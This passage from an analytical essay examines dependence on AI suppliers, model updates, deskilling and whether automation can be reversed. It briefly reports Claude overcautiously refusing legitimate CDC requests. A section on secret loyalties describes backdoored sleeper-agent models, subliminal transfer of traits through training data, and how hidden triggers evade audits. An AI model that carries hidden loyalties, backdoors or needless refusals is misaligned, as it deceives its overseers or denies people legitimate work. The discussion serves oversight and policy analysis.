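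States have not done much better. American and Russian delegates got human checks removed from the draft United Nations rules, even though the checks would have constrained their countries very little, since the rules were only advisory. The United States and Russia are two of the countries whose restraint would matter most.

Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over any decision to use them. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want, and the statement included no inspections. The two presidents may have been able to agree because a leader gains little from letting a machine make that decision. A company that replaces its claims staff, or an army that shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it, expects to gain, so it would want proof that its rivals had stopped too.

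## Retraining, updates and the power of AI suppliers

Competition pushes firms and armies to switch to each better model, but only a few companies train those models. An office whose model cannot learn on the job depends on one of these companies for almost every lasting improvement in the model's skills. The supplier chooses what the next version can do and which requests it refuses. If the supplier also runs the model on its own computers, it decides when to shut down the current version.

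This dependence also restrains the office. A supplier might train its model not to punish people for how they vote. A mayor who wants the model to refuse claims from a district that voted against him could keep rewording his order, and one wording may eventually work. But the model would be no more likely to obey a given order in its second year than on its first day.

A model that learned on the job might become more willing to refuse claims from a district hostile to the mayor. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning in use would amount to a new round of training, aimed at doing well at whatever job the customer sets. The supplier chooses its own training material partly to keep the model's behaviour acceptable, but it would have no say over the mayor's corrections. If the mayor marked every approval from the hostile district as a mistake, the model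 would learn to refuse those claims. People can change in a similar way, as when staff rewarded for billable hours become less honest about their time. The post suggests that suppliers could give such a model a little corrective training each day, and that the risk would be smaller if the model could not become very different from the version the supplier had tested.

Learning on the job would therefore shift power from the supplier to the customer. That is bad if the danger is the customer, such as the mayor, but it might be good if the danger is the supplier, because one company's choices reach all its customers with the next update.

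### What suppliers have withdrawn, withheld and changed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew the model again, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

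A supplier can also cut off a particular customer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which owns the maker of the rival model Grok, bought Cursor. It proposed 12 November, giving Cursor about eleven weeks' notice. Cursor has its own model and could buy from other suppliers. A company that had built its whole product on OpenAI's models would have been much worse off.

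Changing a model's standing instructions can alter its behaviour without any retraining. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, said that somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then published the instructions and promised to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Users noticed within hours because the change was so clumsy, but an instruction to describe a minister's critics slightly less favourably might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

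Retraining can make larger changes to what a model refuses, perhaps without the supplier intending them. The evaluation firm Vals AI asked several models to identify military targets in satellite images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6 per cent of its responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44 per cent to 13. The testers link the rise at Anthropic to a new version of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable", so it seems not to have intended them. A customer who replaced Opus 4.5 with its successors would have got very different limits without asking for them.

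### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers also limit how customers may use a model they already have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how such limits led to a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

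In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later remarked that Hegseth was treating the company as essential to national security in the second threat and as a danger in the first. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,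 and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon's written justification was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could do neither. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot see the users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, it would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Fixed weights therefore protect a customer from its supplier until the next update, if the supplier does not run the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so users had no such protection when it withdrew GPT-4o.

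The same arrangement left Anthropic unable to enforce its own rules. It could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. Refusals trained into a model work without monitoring, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

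### Two rulings and a pending appeal

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

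On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the supply chain risk label under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", as reported in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority did not dispute the California ruling, because it thought that this law concerns what a company does and not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way does not pose the kind of risk the law describes, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon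 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings have some basis in how the technology works. Judge Lin was right that Anthropic cannot access a model it has already delivered. Katsas's concern makes more sense for the next model, because the Pentagon would have to get it from a company that shapes what its models refuse. At a hearing in May he also worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every supplier's models are unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI of its kind.

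On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected it to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

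### Whether the state overruled its supplier

Hegseth replaced Anthropic instead of carrying out his threat to force it to lift its two restrictions. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had several to choose from, because records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the military has close ties to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

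The government's side has a good democratic argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that military operations become uncertain if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Amodei was not elected, and letting a company decide which lawful orders an army carries out would also concentrate power.

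But lawful uses can include harmful ones, and a supplier's refusal is among the few obstacles left when the people who might have refused are no longer there. The refusal worked much as Richardson's did in 1973, alerting the public before somebody else did the job. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are binding, the Pentagon changed supplier but is still subject to the limits. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", though OpenAI is a rival of his company.

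The appeals ruling could also weaken a safeguard against coups. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds in such refusals may give the government a legal reason to exclude it.

The government has less bargaining power over an AI supplier when it has no good substitute. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Participants in a trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, although nobody has published how serious they were. In December 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to American public-sector security teams, but only those that had passed its own verification programme, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). So a private company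 now decides which government teams can use it. Davidson and colleagues count such exclusive access among their main risk factors for a coup, because a few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves.

### How a secret loyalty could outlast a model

Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, so the government could object to them. Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve the law while working for a small group. They think the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk, especially once AI systems loyal only to those leaders have replaced the engineers who might object.

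A supplier could pass a secret loyalty from one model to the next through retraining, even if none of the models learns on the job. Companies use existing models to write training material, grade answers and write code for the next version. A secretly loyal model could slip a few thousand examples that teach the same loyalty into the millions it writes, and its successor could do the same. Davidson and colleagues imagine this continuing until an army buys one of the later systems.

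Training examples might pass on a loyalty without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although a person reading the lists would have seen only numbers. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, so it is a bigger concern when a supplier continues training an existing model than when it trains a new one from scratch.

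Each retraining also gives auditors another chance to find the loyalty. If they had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching it in each version, the probability that it would go undetected through five versions would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. But if they used the same methods every time and missed it for the same reason, the probability would stay close to 70 per cent.

The best-known experiments on detection test for hidden behaviour in general, not loyalty to a person. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it made them better at recognising the real trigger, and so at hiding the flaw. MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success in *Simple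 probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), where they measured the models' internal activity and could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They warned that the method might have worked so well partly because the behaviour had been trained into the models artificially.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real investigation. The researchers gave a model a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded within three days. The fourth team failed, and it could only converse with the model, as is the case for most customers. All of these experiments involved Anthropic's researchers, and the auditors were looking for a flaw that existed. An auditor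 who finds nothing in a real model can't be sure that the model has no flaw.

### What it is worth to test a model that stays the same

A fixed model is easier to test because the results stay valid. If a tester tries 3,000 typical requests and the model mishandles none, she can be 95 per cent confident that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 such requests, since the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ 3,000. This still holds six months later if the requests and instructions have not changed much.

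If 200 offices each had a copy that learned from its own work, the same assurance would take 3,000 tests per copy every day, or 600,000 in all. Even that might not be enough, because, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, a model with months of experience may act on a long chain of events that testers cannot recreate before release. The paper considers the problem smaller when the model stores what it learns as text, which people can read.

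However, ordinary tests provide little evidence about whether a model has a deliberately hidden trigger. If a loyalty activates on a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possible sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

Testing is also less useful when the supplier does it, because a supplier that had planted a loyalty in the model would be unlikely to report it. If the supplier also runs the model, a customer can't easily check that the model answering today is the one that passed. A customer that holds the weights can check by computing a short code from them that changes if any weight does. The Pentagon does its own testing, but a city housing office lacks the staff and bargaining power to do the same. Testing by suppliers is already in dispute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices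 on 16 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, and OpenAI called the suit unfair.

### Open models, rival suppliers, contracts and audits

An open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, gives the most complete protection from a supplier. The office can run it on its own computers, so no company can withdraw it, alter its instructions or impose new limits. But the best open models are behind the best closed ones. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

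If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three and a half to seven months, a model three months behind the best can complete tasks about 55 to 75 per cent as long, and a model a year behind can complete tasks between a tenth and a third as long. Even a year's lag may not matter much for housing claims, but three months could matter a great deal in a contest between two armies, or between a government and the hackers attacking it.

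Open models also prevent suppliers from restraining their customers. The mayor could download one and train it to stop refusing requests, and no company could stop him. But open models don't end dependence on suppliers entirely, because the office would still have to wait for somebody to publish the next version.

Similarly, rival suppliers stop any one company from dictating terms, but they also make it easy for a government to replace a company that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon did. A refusal would restrain a government only if most suppliers refused too, and competition for contracts makes that less likely.

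Contracts can give a customer notice before a model is withdrawn, or the right to keep running the version it has. An independent party could hold a copy of the weights and release it if the supplier broke the agreement. Such terms would have helped GPT-4o's users, but they had little bargaining power. Contracts restrain the customer less reliably, because a supplier that cannot see how an army uses its model has to learn of a breach from someone inside the army.

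Outside audits could address secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, and that security measures work even against the company's own senior executives. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported mandatory annual audits by independent experts and a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". Such controls would help if a model became dangerous, but whoever held them could also cut off every hospital and housing office that relied on the model.

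## Whether reliance on fixed models can be undone

An office that dislikes its supplier's next model can buy from a rival, or turn the model off and give the work back to people. Gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe only if people can no longer take the work back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent when humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still be able to make effective decisions, replace the machines and change the institutions. People could also be permanently disempowered while living in comfort.

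Reliance on fixed models can usually be undone, but with some difficulty. A practical measure of that difficulty is the time and money an institution would need before people could do the job again to an acceptable standard. Both can increase if people have lost the skill, the employer has dismissed the staff and lost the records, other systems depend on the automated one, or those who gain from the arrangement fight to keep it.

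### The price of bringing 180 clerks back

The office that settles 10,000 cases a day has cut its clerks from 200 to 20. If each clerk could train two recruits at a time and training took three months, the office would have 60 clerks after three months, 180 after six and all 200 after nine. Getting back to 200 would take a year if it had kept only five clerks, and 15 months if it had kept one. If it had kept none, nobody could train the first recruits.

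The time an office needs to return to human staff rises slowly as it dismisses clerks, then jumps when the last experienced one leaves. Keeping the last five clerks therefore matters more for reversibility than keeping the hundred dismissed before them. The office could also leave the model running while it trained new clerks, so claimants would not have to wait nine months.

Money is the larger problem. At €250 a day, 180 more clerks would cost about €11 million a year, and a council that has spent the savings on schools would have to find that money again. This estimate also holds only if the remaining clerks can still settle an ordinary claim, and they may have handled only exceptions for years.

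### Whether doctors lose their eye

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors are judged partly by the share of examinations in which they find an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After the software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the margin of error for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage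 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

The study measured doctors' unassisted work during months when they were still regularly using the software in other examinations, so it can't show whether lost skill comes back. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* incorrectly describes the result as what happened when access to the technology suddenly disappeared.

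The fall may not be due to AI, since the study was observational. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so detection should have risen slightly. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects what they find. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the examinations that did use AI, also below the earlier rate. Either the software did not make up for what the doctors had lost, or something unrelated lowered detection in every examination that winter.

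A Norwegian trial came closer to testing reversibility because it took the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before they had the software and in 30.0 per cent after they lost it. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software, but this gain did not clearly last after they lost it.

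Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may fade once the software is gone. That is plausible, but the trial could have missed a real loss. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have risen slightly or fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the beginners were learning throughout, which could have hidden some decline.

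*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The doctors in both colonoscopy studies kept performing the procedure themselves, so neither study covers people who stop doing the work entirely. A caseworker who has not decided a claim for five years has lost more practice than those doctors did. A young person who was never hired has no skill to recover, so the recent fall in hiring of young workers in some exposed occupations may do more to make automation irreversible than the loss of skill among existing workers.

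### A recipe nobody had written down

Losing staff and records can make work hard to resume, even without AI. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for the W76 nuclear warhead. When it needed more in the 2000s, the responsible agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile* (2009). The factory was also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

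The agency spent $69 million on production problems, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late. Lost knowledge was only one cause. GAO also blames an unrealistic construction schedule, disputes over safety rules and a failure to use the pilot plant for practice. The episode is mildly encouraging, because a rich state eventually recovered a lost skill that it badly wanted back. Recovery would have been harder if a hundred agencies had lost different skills at once and all needed engineers from the same small pool.

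An office can return to human work more easily if it uses a fixed-weight model with notes than if its model learns on the job. The notes record the model's corrections in a form people can read, and they could serve as the start of a training manual. If the model had learned on the job, five years of experience might exist only as changes to billions of weights, which no clerk could read. However, notes may leave out the reasons for a rule, as Patel found with his coding assistant's summaries.

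### Two tax systems that were hard to replace

The IRS, the American tax authority, keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a 1960s system called the Individual Master File. Parts of it are written in outdated programming languages that few people still know. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that almost all of the agency's other systems depend, directly or indirectly, on the file's output. The IRS began to replace it in 2009 and had spent $2 billion by September 2024. One major milestone slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023. In March 2025 the agency paused its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities.

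The master file was hard to replace because the agency had to keep collecting nearly $5 trillion a year while engineers rebuilt the part that everything else relied on. This was true even though the software never learned anything and did nothing to prevent its replacement. A language model that drafts letters would be much easier to remove, but one whose decisions fed the payments system, the fraud checks and the courts' case files would be more like the master file.

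The IRS put a new processing engine into use in 2025, but Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026) reports that the job is unfinished and the agency lost 31 per cent of its IT staff in less than a year. Its leaders hope that generative AI will convert the old code, though an employee said that "they don't have the right tools for us yet". If AI becomes good at this, it could make old systems cheaper to replace. The agency would then depend on AI to replace its older software, and would have fewer people able to check the result.

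Denmark's experience was worse. In 2013 the tax authority introduced EFI, software meant to fully automate the collection of debts to the state. The Danish Debt Collection Agency's *In case of debt collection errors* explains that the state suspended automated collection in September 2015 because of faults. Accenture (2015), a consultancy that examined the software that month, concluded that repairing it would amount to starting over.

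Staff could not simply take over the software's work. Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, reports that the authority had already moved staff from other functions to do by hand what the software could not. Unpaid debts grew by 19.3 billion kroner in the year to June 2016, to about 91.7 billion, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danes owe the state over 90 billion kroner* (2016). By 2019 they had reached 117 billion, and an economist quoted in The Local's *Tax authority woes leave Danish state out of pocket by billions* (2019) named EFI as a key reason.

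The Danish government did restore some jobs. Reuters' *Denmark launches major overhaul of tax authority after scandals* (2017) reports that it partly reversed a decade of cuts among tax inspectors, though the software may have had little to do with those cuts. But for debt collection it bought another automated system. According to *The Danish Ministry of Taxation debt collection*, by Netcompany, which helped build the replacement, new business debts are expected to finish moving over in 2027, twelve years after the suspension. Denmark replaced a bad system without returning the work to people, and it may never have wanted to. This kind of reversal is less reassuring for people's leverage, because an institution can replace its software many times without ever needing its clerks again.

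### When everyone uses the same model

An office can recover from reliance on a fixed model more easily if other offices still do things differently, since it can hire their staff, copy their methods or notice that their results are better. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same system, removes much of this help.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a simple case in which two firms hire in turn from the same list of applicants. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either firm's recruiter. If both firms use it, the second hires the next applicant on the same ranking, errors included. A recruiter working independently would make different errors, and might pick a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some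 conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if neither had used it. Neither firm would then have a reason to be the only one to give up the algorithm.

The harm to applicants can be much greater. Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject a good candidate 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, she will almost certainly get an offer from at least one, but if they all use one model that always gives the same answer, she has a 20 per cent chance of getting none.

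Later tests suggest that real systems fall between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, though building on a shared base model had mixed effects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different suppliers. An army that buys its AI from several suppliers is therefore less protected against shared mistakes than the number of suppliers suggests.

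Using the same model everywhere can also make errors faster to correct. Once somebody finds a shared error, one update can fix it in every office, whereas 200 offices with their own habits would need 200 corrections. But a shared error is harder to find when no office gets a different result.

### Those who would lose by going back

In the bargaining example, the firm gained 30 at its workers' expense when it bought the model, so going back would cost the firm 30 and give the workers 30. But the owner can decide alone to spend part of that 30 on lawyers and lobbyists, while the workers first have to organise.

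Tax filing offers a real example of this kind of opposition. ProPublica reported in 2019 that Intuit, which sells TurboTax, had fought for two decades to stop the American government from offering free online filing. The IRS launched such a service, Direct File, in 2024, and Government Executive reports that the agency has since closed it. The case shows how long an industry will defend an arrangement that people find inconvenient, though it does not prove that the companies' opposition caused the closure, since the administration was also cutting the agency in other ways.

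Power concentration makes this obstacle much more serious, because the person who could order a return to human staff may be the one who benefits from the models. The mayor who replaced his clerks to punish a district will not rehire them. His successor could, since training clerks takes nine months, well within a term of office. But if the mayor no longer has to face elections, how quickly clerks can learn makes little difference.

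### Old values, old versions and human upkeep

A fixed-weight model can preserve attitudes from the time it was trained. Until 2005, for example, British benefits offices treated a same-sex couple as two single people. A model trained on those decisions would have kept doing so until somebody intervened. One line in its instructions could have changed the rule, but would have done less to change a subtler habit, such as doubting certain kinds of claimant. If people also learned from the model what a normal decision looks like, fewer of them might notice anything to correct.

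A fixed model goes out of date, so people have to write notes, check results and install new versions. Each task gives them a chance to ask whether their office should use the model at all. A system that kept itself up to date would give them fewer chances to do so.

The chance to change or replace a fixed system helps only if someone uses it. Programmers have maintained the IRS master file for about sixty years, through many changes in tax law, and the agency still depends on it. Officials could have corrected Robodebt's rules at any time, but for years they did not. Maintenance does ensure that someone in the office understands the system, provided the office's own staff do the work and not the supplier's.

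An office that holds the weights of an earlier model can also go back to it if a new one behaves badly, though it would lose the corrections made since unless it kept the notes. Engineers could save copies of a model that learned on the job, but restoring the January copy in June would erase five months of experience, so the office would be reluctant to do it. Going back to an earlier model does not bring back the clerks whom AI replaced. It makes mistakes easier to undo, which may make people more willing to rely on AI in the first place.

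The strongest argument for permanent lock-in concerns systems far more capable than fixed models. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it ran on AI with general abilities like a person's. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and reinterpret the founders' wishes. Digital information can be copied without error, so an institution could store a detailed record of its values, or the AI systems that first interpreted them, and consult the originals whenever a dispute arose. If it also had unrivalled economic and military power, outsiders could not overthrow it.

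Fixed weights would be useful to such an institution, because stored copies that never change are part of what makes this possible. But the AI would also have to handle situations its makers never imagined, defend the institution and do all the physical work of maintaining itself. Obsolete tax software, correlated errors and the colonoscopy results all involve existing technology, and none suggests that anything close to this is possible today. An institution run by current models would still need people to repair its computers, write its notes and train its next version, and those people could stop it by refusing together.
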